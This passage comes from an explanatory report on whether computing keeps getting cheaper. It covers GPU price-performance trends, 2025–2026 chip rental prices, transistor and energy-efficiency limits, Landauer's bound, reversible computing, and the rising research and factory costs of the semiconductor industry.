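| 16-bit operations per inflation-adjusted dollar | 28-fold | 1.7 years |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimates for the GB200, a product built around the same GPU. These estimates imply that the GB200 cost about 4.7 times as much as the P100. The arithmetic in all four rows is correct, but only the last row shows how the price of a fixed kind of calculation changed.

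Replacing the B200 with its 2025 successor, the GB300, changes the answer again. Epoch AI finds a 37-fold gain per dollar from the P100 to the GB300 by multiplying a chip's operations by the number of bits in each, and on that measure the GB300 is well ahead of the GB200. But Nvidia tuned the new chip for 4-bit arithmetic, which it does about 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic instead of the usual twice. This made 4-bit arithmetic much cheaper, but 16-bit arithmetic is slightly more expensive than it was on the GB200 a year earlier. At 16 bits, the gain per dollar since the P100 is only about 24-fold, which over nine years is a doubling every two years.

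Computing per dollar for conventional processors rose by about a quarter in total from 2015 to 2022, according to Coyle and Hampton's average.

### Which gains can repeat

Halving the precision is the clearest example of a gain that runs out. Designers have gone from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more remain before each number is a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that the widths can keep shrinking, because calculations with very short numbers are less useful. Sparsity gave a twofold gain, but only for suitable data. Designers can also shrink circuits that AI doesn't need, as they have with 64-bit arithmetic, but they can reuse that space only once.

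These gains make up a good part of the measured trend, even in series that seem to hold precision fixed. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit performance for those years. This means their 16-bit series includes one halving of precision. Their 32-bit series switches in 2020 to TensorFloat-32, a tensor-core format that keeps only 19 bits despite its name.

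Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit hardware and tensor cores together raised performance about tenfold. Their trend in 16-bit performance per dollar compounds to a gain of about 730-fold over 18 years, after inflation. Without the tenfold step, the gain would be roughly 73-fold, and the doubling time would lengthen from 1.9 years to 2.9. This probably removes too much, because tensor cores have grown with each generation, so some of their contribution was not a one-time gain. Still, it suggests an underlying doubling time noticeably longer than Hernandez's two years.

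Nvidia's 2024 generation of GPUs joins two pieces of silicon, each close to the largest that manufacturers can print, and Del Sozzo and colleagues count the pair as one GPU. Engineers could go on joining more pieces to make larger chips, which would raise performance per chip. But the buyer pays for each piece, so the cost of a calculation would hardly change.

For sixty years, engineers have repeatedly put more and cheaper transistors into a given area. Bill Dally credited manufacturing with a 2.5-fold gain over a decade, which is a doubling only every seven and a half years. Physical limits will determine how much more manufacturing can contribute, and designers may yet add to those gains by finding new kinds of specialisation.

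### What buyers paid in 2025 and 2026

All these estimates depend on prices that are hard to observe. Nvidia usually announces no official price for its best datacentre chips and negotiates with large customers. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar analysis because they had no official price for them. Epoch AI's sales-based series is closer to what buyers paid, but it stops at the end of 2025 and gives most chips a single price for the whole period. One exception is the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at $30,000 in that year and $26,000 in 2025.

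Much of the price is profit. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 per cent in the quarter to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and Nvidia expects it to slip to 71 or 72 per cent in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At a margin of 74.8 per cent, something that costs Nvidia $1 to supply sells for about $4. At 50 per cent it would sell for $2, so competition alone could double price-performance for buyers without any technical progress. Google's own AI chips give some indication of the size of this effect. In late 2025 its TPU v6e gave about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 in Epoch AI's data, but Epoch AI priced the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, with no margin for Google.

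Memory then became scarce too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that by early 2026 contract prices for two common types were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations, which further tightened the supply of computing.

Rents show the effect most clearly because the hardware stays the same while the price changes. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and some customers renewed at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as newer chips arrived. In October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised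 price at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Rents have clearly risen since 2025, but the size of the full rise is uncertain because these indexes cover different kinds of contract.

Switching to newer chips helped renters little. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B300, the GPU in the GB300, at $10.85 an hour in late November. That is between three and four times the October price of an H100, depending on which of the two H100 figures is used. Measured by operations times bits, the B300 is about three and a half times as powerful as the H100. A renter who switched got between 11 per cent less and 15 per cent more computing per dollar, and distinctly less at 16 bits. The B300 also has more and faster memory, which may be what customers are paying for.

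Only the oldest chips got cheaper to rent. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that the median advertised price for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. For chips released since 2024, it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, though some of that increase may reflect expensive new models joining the group.

High margins hid part of the fall in cost up to 2025, and scarcity reversed the fall for many renters in 2026. It is not yet clear whether it also reversed for buyers, because Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, was only reaching cloud companies in the autumn of 2026. These movements are small on the scale that interests Hernandez. The rise in H100 rental prices between October 2025 and March 2026 cancels about 11 months of progress at the old rate, and a shortage would have to worsen every year to change the doubling time over a decade.

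## How much further will physics let it go?

Shortages can stop computing from getting cheaper for a year or two, but physics could stop it permanently. The size of atoms limits how many transistors fit on a chip, heat limits how many of them can work at once, and thermodynamics limits how much computing a joule of energy can do. Price has no physical limit of its own, but it depends on all three. Transistors are already shrinking much more slowly than they used to, and the energy efficiency of today's kind of silicon circuit can probably double seven or eight more times. Computing on machines that erase data as they work could not keep getting cheaper at the old rate for a century unless energy became millions of times cheaper.

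### Transistor size and leakage

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or node, after a length in nanometres, but that length hasn't matched any real part of the chip since fin-shaped transistors arrived around 2012. TSMC made Nvidia's H100 on a "5 nm" node. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) divided the H100's area by its 80 billion transistors and found that there is, on average, one transistor per square about 100 nanometres wide. Silicon's crystal pattern repeats every half a nanometre, so about 200 repeats fit along each side.

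Transistors are still some way from the limit set by the size of atoms, but shrinking has already slowed. *Moore’s Law, past and future* estimates the smallest area a transistor could occupy by multiplying the distance between neighbouring gates by the distance between neighbouring wires. On this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002. The pace then eased a little, though fin-shaped transistors prolonged the trend for another decade. The "2 nm" node has confirmed a marked levelling off. The industry's own roadmap forecasts that stacking will replace shrinking in the 2030s. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. If each piece is about as large as the H100, density has roughly doubled in four years.

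A shrinking transistor stops working properly before it reaches the size of an atom. When it is off, an energy barrier under its gate holds the electrons back. Electrons tunnel through the barrier if it is one to three nanometres thick, and heat carries them over it if it is too low. Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, cites a 2015 estimate that heat would start to switch silicon transistors at random once their gates were shorter than four or five nanometres. Other materials could allow shorter gates. A team at Tsinghua University has reported a transistor with a 0.34-nanometre gate, made of graphene and molybdenum disulfide, though a chipmaker would have to produce hundreds of billions of them on every chip.

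Limits of this kind have moved before. Leakage had grown from about 0.01 per cent of switching power on one-micrometre processes to about 10 per cent at 100 nanometres, and in the early 2000s the industry's forecasters expected it to account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. Ho and colleagues show that if each of the H100's transistors leaked 10 billionths of an ampere, a typical figure for the older flat design, the chip would waste 520 watts, nearly three-quarters of its power rating. With the leakage that one study measured in fin-shaped transistors, it would waste about a hundredth of a watt.

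### Epoch AI's forecast of a plateau

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, the researchers turned the size limit into a date. They fitted the performance of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to two variables, the number of cores and the process node:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(node in nanometres)

This explained 95 per cent of the variation. They then projected both variables forward, with the number of cores doubling every 2.7 years and the node halving every 4.8, until each hit a limit. For the node, they assumed a floor of about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and put most of the probability on limits below 3 nanometres. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors in each. No GPU in the data had fewer than 600,000 transistors per core, and they assumed the limit was near that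 figure. The median dates for reaching the two limits are 2030 and 2033. In the projection, GPU performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) without tensor cores.

The table lists specifications for two 2026 chips, one from Nvidia and one from AMD. The power figures are less certain than the others. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports Rubin's power, and ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) gives a rough figure for AMD's chip, because AMD has not disclosed it.

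| | Nvidia Rubin | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, without tensor cores | 1.3×10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 3.15×10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| 16-bit | 4×10¹⁵ | 5×10¹⁵ |
| 4-bit | 3.5×10¹⁶ | 4×10¹⁶ |
| Transistors | 336 billion | 320 billion |
| Power | 2.3 kW | over 2 kW |

Both chips are already in the range where the model predicts that progress will stop. We can't yet tell much from this about whether the forecast is right, because the range spans a factor of ten and the MI455X is twice as fast at 32 bits as the chip it replaces. If the best GPUs keep to the model's trend, one would pass the top of the range in about 2031, so we can soon test the forecast.

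The equation has held up well. The MI455X's speed and clock frequency imply about 65,500 arithmetic units working in parallel, which roughly correspond to cores in the model. For that many cores on a 2 nm node, the equation predicts 2.4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s, three-quarters of the chip's actual speed.

The atomic floor is much weaker evidence for a plateau than the slowdown in density. Epoch AI applied an atomic limit to the node name because, in its data, that number tracked the transistor's smallest real dimension. But the gates on a "3 nm" chip are 48 nanometres apart, and reaching a label of 0.7 nm would not in itself mean reaching a physical limit. The published limits that Epoch AI collected also refer to different parts of the transistor, including gate length, fin width and the thickness of the insulating oxide. One of these could reach its minimum while the others kept shrinking.

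The model also leaves out stacked designs and assumes that GPUs stay roughly the same size, but AMD has spread the MI455X's computing circuits over eight pieces of silicon, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X*. And 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores no longer matters much to AI developers. Rubin is about 270 times as fast at 4 bits, so developers might hardly notice if the plateau arrived on schedule.

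Epoch AI also puts the plateau at 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. This must be a mistake, because that is about the total number of operations a GPU at the plateau would perform in three years. If the GPU cost $10,000, a dollar would buy 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations.

### Heat

Designers can also make a chip faster by giving it more power, and they have relied heavily on this recently. The H100 is rated at 700 watts, the MI455X's predecessor drew up to 1,400, and Nvidia reportedly raised Rubin's rating from 1,800 to 2,300 before launch. Rubin performs four times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100 but uses 3.3 times the power, so it performs only about a quarter more operations per joule.

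For a chip that is already as hot as it can safely get,

operations per second = watts the cooling can remove × operations per joule

Better cooling raises the first factor. Liquid now flows directly over the hottest parts of AMD's system, whose racks draw as much as 245 kilowatts. Stacking makes cooling harder, because ten layers of circuits produce ten times as much heat as one, and the heat has to leave through about the same surface. Constantin explains that memory has an extra difficulty: stored bits fade faster when they are hot, so the chip has to refresh them more often, which produces more heat. Stacking can fit more transistors into a given area, but engineers need better cooling or less energy per operation to run them all at full speed.

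### How efficient silicon can get

The energy efficiency of computers has followed a trend similar to Moore's law. Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues found that from the 1940s the number of operations a computer performs per joule doubled about every 1.57 years, a pattern now called Koomey's law. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026), one operation took about 100 joules in the 1940s and takes on the order of a trillionth of a joule on a modern AI chip.

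Energy efficiency has improved more slowly this century. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years after 2000. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, found 2.29 years for the most efficient supercomputers between 2008 and 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives two years for AI chips.

At fixed precision, the most recent figures are worse than any of these. In 64-bit arithmetic, the most efficient supercomputer performed 72.7 billion operations per second per watt in November 2024, according to TOP500 (2024). TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026) puts the record at only 73.3 billion, and the top three machines all used a chip of the H100's generation. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 performs 1.4×10¹² operations per joule and Rubin about 1.7×10¹². Four years of growth at 40 per cent a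 year would have brought Rubin to 5.4×10¹². At 8 bits, Rubin is about 2.7 times as efficient as the H100, and it can also use 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot. Most of the recent progress in efficiency has therefore come from using shorter numbers, and that source of gains is close to running out.

How far the energy per operation can still fall depends on the kind of circuit. Nearly all processors use CMOS, which builds logic from complementary pairs of silicon transistors. Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy that a CMOS chip could spend on a 4-bit operation by adding the cost of switching transistors to the cost of charging the wires between them:

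energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The estimate starts from a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with about 300 transistors. Perhaps a tenth of these switch at any moment, which gives a minimum of 30 switches. Real chips have far more overhead. If every transistor in an H100 worked on 16-bit operations, there would be 148,000 for each operation in progress, compared with about 4,800 in a bare 16-bit multiplier. The estimate therefore ranges from 30 to 3,000 switches.

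The wires are the tighter constraint. Their capacitance per centimetre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, and their energy use depends on the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage is the most effective way to reduce it. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but at that level a transistor passes only about four times as much current when on as when off, which is too small a difference for complex logic to work reliably. Ho and colleagues assume a limit between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 0.25 volts, which would cut the energy used by the wires eightfold. Circuits also switch more slowly at low voltage, so the most energy-efficient chip may not provide the most computing for its purchase price.

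Their central estimate is 4.7×10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. They assume that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy, which gives 2.9×10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. That leaves room for 7.7 doublings, or 15 years at the old rate. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which puts the remaining improvement between about 40-fold and 1,000-fold.

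Katti and colleagues see much less room for improvement. They put the CMOS floor at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation and cite Ho and colleagues in support. But Ho and colleagues' figures come to 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16 bits. Current hardware is also below the 100-femtojoule floor, since Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt site full of Rubin GPUs imply about 70 femtojoules per 4-bit operation.

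### The century sum

The absolute limit for ordinary computing comes from erasing information. When a circuit resets a bit, two possible states become one, and afterwards nothing in the circuit records which of the two it was in. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that this loss must release heat of at least

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can pay for at most 3.5×10²⁰ erasures.

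A Rubin site performs about 1.6×10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule. If each operation erased only one bit, efficiency could improve 220 million-fold, or just under 28 doublings, before reaching the limit. But each operation erases more than one bit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) notes that a calculation takes in two numbers and puts out one, so an 8-bit operation loses at least eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. By the same reasoning, a 16-bit operation loses about 20. Reliability takes still more energy, because a bit with energy only just above the thermal noise will flip by accident. Ho and colleagues think that dependable storage needs one or two orders of magnitude more energy than Landauer's minimum.

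| Limit, for 16-bit operations | Operations per joule | Doublings left | Years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' central estimate for CMOS | 2.9×10¹⁴ | 7.5 | 15 |
| Landauer limit, 20 erasures, 100-fold margin for reliability | 1.7×10¹⁷ | 17 | 33 |
| Landauer limit, 20 erasures | 1.7×10¹⁹ | 23 | 47 |
| Landauer limit, one erasure | 3.5×10²⁰ | 28 | 55 |
| Needed for a century at the old rate | 1.8×10²⁷ | 50 | 100 |

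Even on the most generous assumption, efficiency reaches its limit in the early 2080s, 22 doublings short of a full century of growth. For the trend to last the whole century, an operation would have to use about five million times less energy than erasing one bit does.

Hernandez's trend concerns price, however, and the sum limits price only through the cost of electricity:

operations per dollar ≤ operations per joule × joules per dollar

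At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules. That limits computing to about 10²² sixteen-bit operations per dollar under the CMOS estimate, and about 6×10²⁶ under the Landauer limit with 20 erasures per operation. An H100 that costs $30,000 and runs at full power for five years delivers about 5×10¹⁸ operations per dollar, including electricity.

### What escapes the sum

Most of the cost of computing is still hardware. Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, a tenth of the price of the chip. If energy efficiency stopped improving now but chips kept getting cheaper to make, the full cost of a calculation could still fall 11-fold before only the cost of electricity remained. That is about three and a half doublings of computation per dollar. Combined with a 207-fold gain in energy efficiency, the cost would fall about 2,300-fold,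 or 11 doublings. Owners would also have less reason to replace their chips if newer models were not much better, and using a chip for ten years instead of five would halve the hardware cost of each operation.

Price-performance as usually measured could keep rising after that, because it leaves out the cost of electricity. If a factory made chips for almost nothing, measured price-performance would rise enormously while users' power bills stayed the same. The usual measure is a reasonable guide to what computing costs over a few decades, but it could become badly misleading over a century.

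Cheaper energy raises the ceiling in direct proportion, so a tenfold fall in the price of electricity adds a little over three doublings. Fifty doublings from the H100's cost would exceed the Landauer ceiling with 20 erasures by a factor of about eight million, so electricity would have to become about eight million times cheaper to allow them. More plentiful energy would allow far more computing in total, but each operation would use as much energy as before. Forethought estimates that AI chips could use 300,000 times as much energy as they do now with Earth-based solar power and a larger share of electricity, and a further billion times as much with power collected in space.

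Refrigerating a chip doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the formula gives a minimum for the chip itself of about a quarter of the room-temperature figure. But even a perfect refrigerator uses 2.9 joules to pump each joule of heat back up to room temperature, which brings the total back to exactly the room-temperature minimum. A computer in deep space could radiate its heat to surroundings at about 3 kelvin, which would lower the limit a hundredfold and allow between six and seven more doublings of efficiency. On Earth, cooling can still benefit real circuits, which use far more energy than the limit, because cold transistors leak less and can run at lower voltages.

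In principle, reversible computing avoids the limit altogether, because Landauer's minimum applies only to erasure. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the first two, and applying the gate again restores the original bits. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can be done reversibly. The machine saves its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs its steps backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything.

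The electronics have to change as well. A normal circuit charges a wire by connecting it abruptly to the full supply voltage, which wastes half of C × V² as heat, where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. If the voltage rises gradually over a time t, the loss is roughly (R × C/t) × C × V², where R is the resistance, so doubling the time halves the loss. Ho and colleagues left gradually charged circuits out of their estimate because designers would have to rework the devices so that signals arrive in sync.

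A reversible chip that takes ten times as long over each operation wastes a tenth of the energy, but its owner needs ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. If an operation that takes time t costs h × t in hardware and e/t in energy, the total is lowest when the two costs are equal, at 2 × √(h × e). Making hardware a hundred times cheaper then cuts the total cost only tenfold. So if the price of chips kept halving every two years and nothing else improved, the cost of computing would halve every four. Reversible machines could keep that cost falling exponentially past the Landauer limit, but at half the old rate unless their circuits also kept getting less wasteful.

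The remaining limits concern speed. In 1962 the biophysicist Hans Bremermann used quantum mechanics to argue that no computer can process more than about 1.4×10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of its mass. The physicist Seth Lloyd reached a similar figure in 2000. A system with energy E can move between distinguishable states at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant, which gives 5.4×10⁵⁰ for a kilogram of matter turned entirely into energy. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would hold that energy in a litre, at more than half a billion degrees. These bounds depend on the energy a computer contains, not on how much it wastes, so they apply to reversible machines too. If a computer as fast as a Rubin GPU weighed one kilogram, and each of its operations took a thousand elementary steps, it would still be about 107 doublings below Lloyd's bound. A century at the old rate would cover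 fewer than half of those doublings.

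## What does it cost to keep the trend going?

More doublings are physically possible, but each costs more than the one before. In 2014 chip companies needed about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a processor every two years. A new leading-edge factory now costs thousands of times what one did in 1970. Rising sales have paid for both so far. If the relationship between research and progress holds, the industry could afford to keep doubling every two years for a few more decades. Keeping that rate up for a full century might take anywhere from 7 per cent to nearly half of world output.

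### Eighteen times the effort

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, arrived at the 18-fold figure by splitting growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Bloom and colleagues assumed that growth followed the strict form of Moore's law, with transistor counts doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014. To measure research effort, they added up the R&D spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, although some of the money paid for equipment and materials. That number rose 18-fold while growth stayed the same, so research productivity must have fallen by the same factor, or 6.8 per cent a year. The period contains 21.5 doublings, so each one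 took about 14 per cent more effort than the last.

The estimated increase in research spending depends heavily on which research is counted. In 1970 three-quarters of Intel's patents concerned semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8 per cent did. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents in semiconductors, the increase fell from 18-fold to 8-fold. A broader count gave a 26-fold increase. For Intel alone the increase was 347-fold, but this mostly reflects the company's growth, since it did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

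Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed criticism in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* They argue that the result depends on how one defines an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that an idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because a doubling now adds far more transistors. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that it was hardly surprising that the next doubling took more people, because chips were already some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s.

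In their reply, Bloom and colleagues say that ideas have no natural unit and that they are studying exponential growth. Percentage growth is the right unit for following Hernandez's trend, because the question is what it costs to keep doubling. Guzey and colleagues accept that the definition of an idea does not affect whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth.

Guzey and colleagues also doubt the 18-fold increase. They reduce it to 8-fold by leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors, as Bloom and colleagues had done, and then to 4-fold by supposing that half of the remaining research concerned other devices, such as solar cells and sensors. If the average researcher also became a quarter as productive because the most talented people went into software, the increase disappears. If ageing, bureaucratic companies also halved everyone's output, doublings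 became easier. Guzey and colleagues don't believe that conclusion, but they want to show that four assumptions, none of them absurd, could reverse the finding.

The most interesting assumption is the one about talent. Bloom and colleagues think their method already allows for differences in ability, since less able researchers earn less and so get less weight. But pay varies much less than ability. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard, only 22 per cent more than the average male graduate.

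Even so, a chipmaker that loses its best engineers to Google or becomes bureaucratic doesn't pay any less for the next doubling. The cause of a slowdown matters more for what happens next, because a faster company can replace a slow one, but if the technology itself is exhausted, further progress requires a new technology.

Intel's inefficiency can't explain the whole rise in research spending. The blog Nintil first compared Intel with its rival AMD. From 1996 to 2015 Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold and AMD's only 2.4-fold, yet AMD's processors later improved much faster. But AMD had started from further behind and had handed its manufacturing to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Nintil therefore also counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, which don't design chips. Their research spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about 8-fold after adjusting for wages. Some of that increase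 came from TSMC, which was much smaller in 1995, taking over work that other companies used to do.

A newer study of American companies in general, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), found that patents per unit of R&D have risen over 45 years, while companies have grown less for a given growth in patents. This weakens the claim that researchers everywhere are running out of ideas. It matters less for chips, because transistor counts measure progress directly, while a patent can represent any amount of it.

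### Rock's law

Factories cost more than research. In 2024 TSMC spent $29 billion on buildings and equipment and $6.4 billion on R&D, according to *From Moore’s Law to Market Rivalry*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics. Rock's law, or Moore's second law, is the rule that the cost of a new chip factory doubles every four years. Moore credited it to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board, according to Conversable Economist (2025).

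The figures in the table come from ICLE, the industry website SemiWiki, the web book *The Fab visualizations*, and *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore 1995), a talk to specialists in printing circuits. None of the figures is adjusted for inflation.

| Date | Cost of a new leading-edge factory | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1970 | $4 million | SemiWiki |
| 1980 | about $200 million | *The Fab visualizations* |
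| Early 1990s | about $1 billion | *The Fab visualizations* |
| 1995 | over $2 billion | Moore |
| 1998 | $3 billion (forecast) | Moore |
| Mid-2020s | $10–20 billion or more | ICLE |

The 1980 figure is the least reliable, because it comes from a book with no named author and implies a 50-fold rise in ten years. The later figures show that Rock's law has slowed down too. If the cost of a factory had doubled every four years from $3 billion in 1998, it would have reached $384 billion by 2026. Even the most expensive projects cost far less. TSMC originally planned to spend $65 billion on three factories in Phoenix, or about $22 billion each, which implies a doubling roughly every ten years since 1998. The comparison is rough because factories differ in size.

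Equipment prices have followed a similar path. When Intel set up its first production line in 1968, a machine cost about $12,000. In 1995 Moore expected one to cost $12 million within a couple of years, which implies a doubling about every three years. The newest lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme-ultraviolet light, cost over $400 million, so the doubling time since then has been nearly six years.

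Such increases need not make computing more expensive, because

cost per transistor = cost of processing a wafer ÷ number of working transistors on it

A wafer is the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips. Between 1968 and the mid-1990s, the machines that print features on wafers became about a thousand times more expensive and handled no more wafers per hour. But each wafer grew to 16 times the area, and the printed lines narrowed from 10 micrometres to 0.25, so 1,600 times as many features fit in the same space. The machine cost per printed feature therefore fell about 25-fold.

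The same calculation shows why slower shrinking is so damaging. Suppose a new process makes each wafer 30 per cent more expensive. If it also doubles the number of transistors, each transistor costs 35 per cent less. If it adds only 20 per cent more transistors, each one costs 8 per cent more, so customers have to want the new process for its speed or lower power use.

### Fewer companies to share the bill

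For decades, companies such as Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments designed their own chips and made them in their own factories. This worked while factories cost millions, but once they cost billions, a company that couldn't keep its factory busy lost a lot of money. Foundries such as TSMC solved the problem by making chips for many customers, whose busy periods fall at different times. Nvidia could then design GPUs without owning a factory.

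Intel, Samsung and TSMC are now the main companies building leading-edge factories for processors. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and the chips need fast memory that only three companies make.

ICLE regards this concentration as efficient, because fewer companies duplicate the same research and each factory runs closer to capacity. It also argues that the leaders' high profits are temporary rewards, which they must spend on the next process or lose their position. Intel's recent history supports the second argument. Its 10 nm process ran into trouble and TSMC overtook it, even though Intel still spent $16.5 billion on R&D in 2024, more than twice as much as TSMC. (Intel's figure includes chip design.)

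But that episode also shows why the number of companies matters. Progress continued when Intel stumbled because TSMC was ready to take the lead, and few companies could now take over if TSMC stumbled. The savings from sharing research are also limited. Merging three companies' identical research programmes would cut the total cost by two-thirds. This one-time saving would offset about 16 years of growth in research effort at the rate Bloom and colleagues found.

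### What the industry plans to build

TSMC's roadmap lists the A16 process for 2027, N2U and A14 for 2028, and A13 and A12 for 2029, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC outlines advanced process roadmap through 2029*. The A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so A14 is nominally a 1.4 nm process.

The gains from each new process are modest. N2U, the last refinement of TSMC's 2 nm generation, offers up to 4 per cent more speed at the same power, or 10 per cent less power at the same speed, than the version before it. When TSMC announced A16 in 2024, it promised up to 10 per cent more transistors in a given area than its improved 2 nm process. For A14, announced in 2025, it promised a little over 20 per cent more logic in a given area than its first 2 nm process. If logic density rose 20 per cent in the three years between 2 nm and A14 and continued at that rate, it would double about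 every 11 years. Many customers may stay at 2 nm until A14 arrives, which would leave fewer to pay for the steps in between.

The longest detailed plan comes from imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the big manufacturers. Its June 2026 roadmap runs to a 0.3 nm-class process in 2038 (Shilov, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, 2026). The plan relies less on making transistors smaller. TechNews' *imec 公布製程藍圖* (2026) describes a shift towards smaller standard cells, vertical stacking, and better power delivery and heat removal. A standard cell is a ready-made block of a few transistors, such as a logic gate, that designers repeat millions of times across a chip. Rearranging its wiring can make it smaller even if its transistors stay the same size.

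Imec expects stacked transistors to become practical at about the 0.7 nm class. Ordinary logic uses transistors in pairs, one that conducts with negative charges (n-type) and one with positive (p-type), which today sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, stacks one on top of the other. At best this halves the area of the pair, doubling density once. At the old rate, density would double six times from 2026 to 2038, so cell design and further shrinking would have to provide the other five doublings. Better cell design is much like the "cleverness" that Moore saw running out in 1975.

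Atom-thin materials could let the transistor itself start shrinking again. A gate controls a thin channel better than a thick one, so a channel a few atoms thick could work with a shorter gate without leaking too much current. Laboratories have made such transistors for years, usually a few at a time. In June 2026 imec, ASML and TSMC demonstrated a way to make both n-type and p-type versions on 300-millimetre wafers, the size that leading factories use, according to *TSMC, ASML and Imec push 2D transistors toward manufacturing* (Wang, 2026). Logic chips need both types, and a factory can't use a method that works only on small samples. But the demonstration doesn't show what these transistors would cost to mass-produce.

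### If sales stop growing

Chip companies pay for all this mainly out of sales. American ones spent about $28 billion on research and capital equipment in 2001 and $119.5 billion in 2024, and the total stayed at around 30 per cent of their revenue throughout, according to ICLE.

Sales have grown because chips have had what Moore called "a fantastically elastic market". When the price of a transistor halves, revenue rises only if customers buy more than twice as many. For most of the industry's history they have done so, because they found new uses for computing as it became cheaper.

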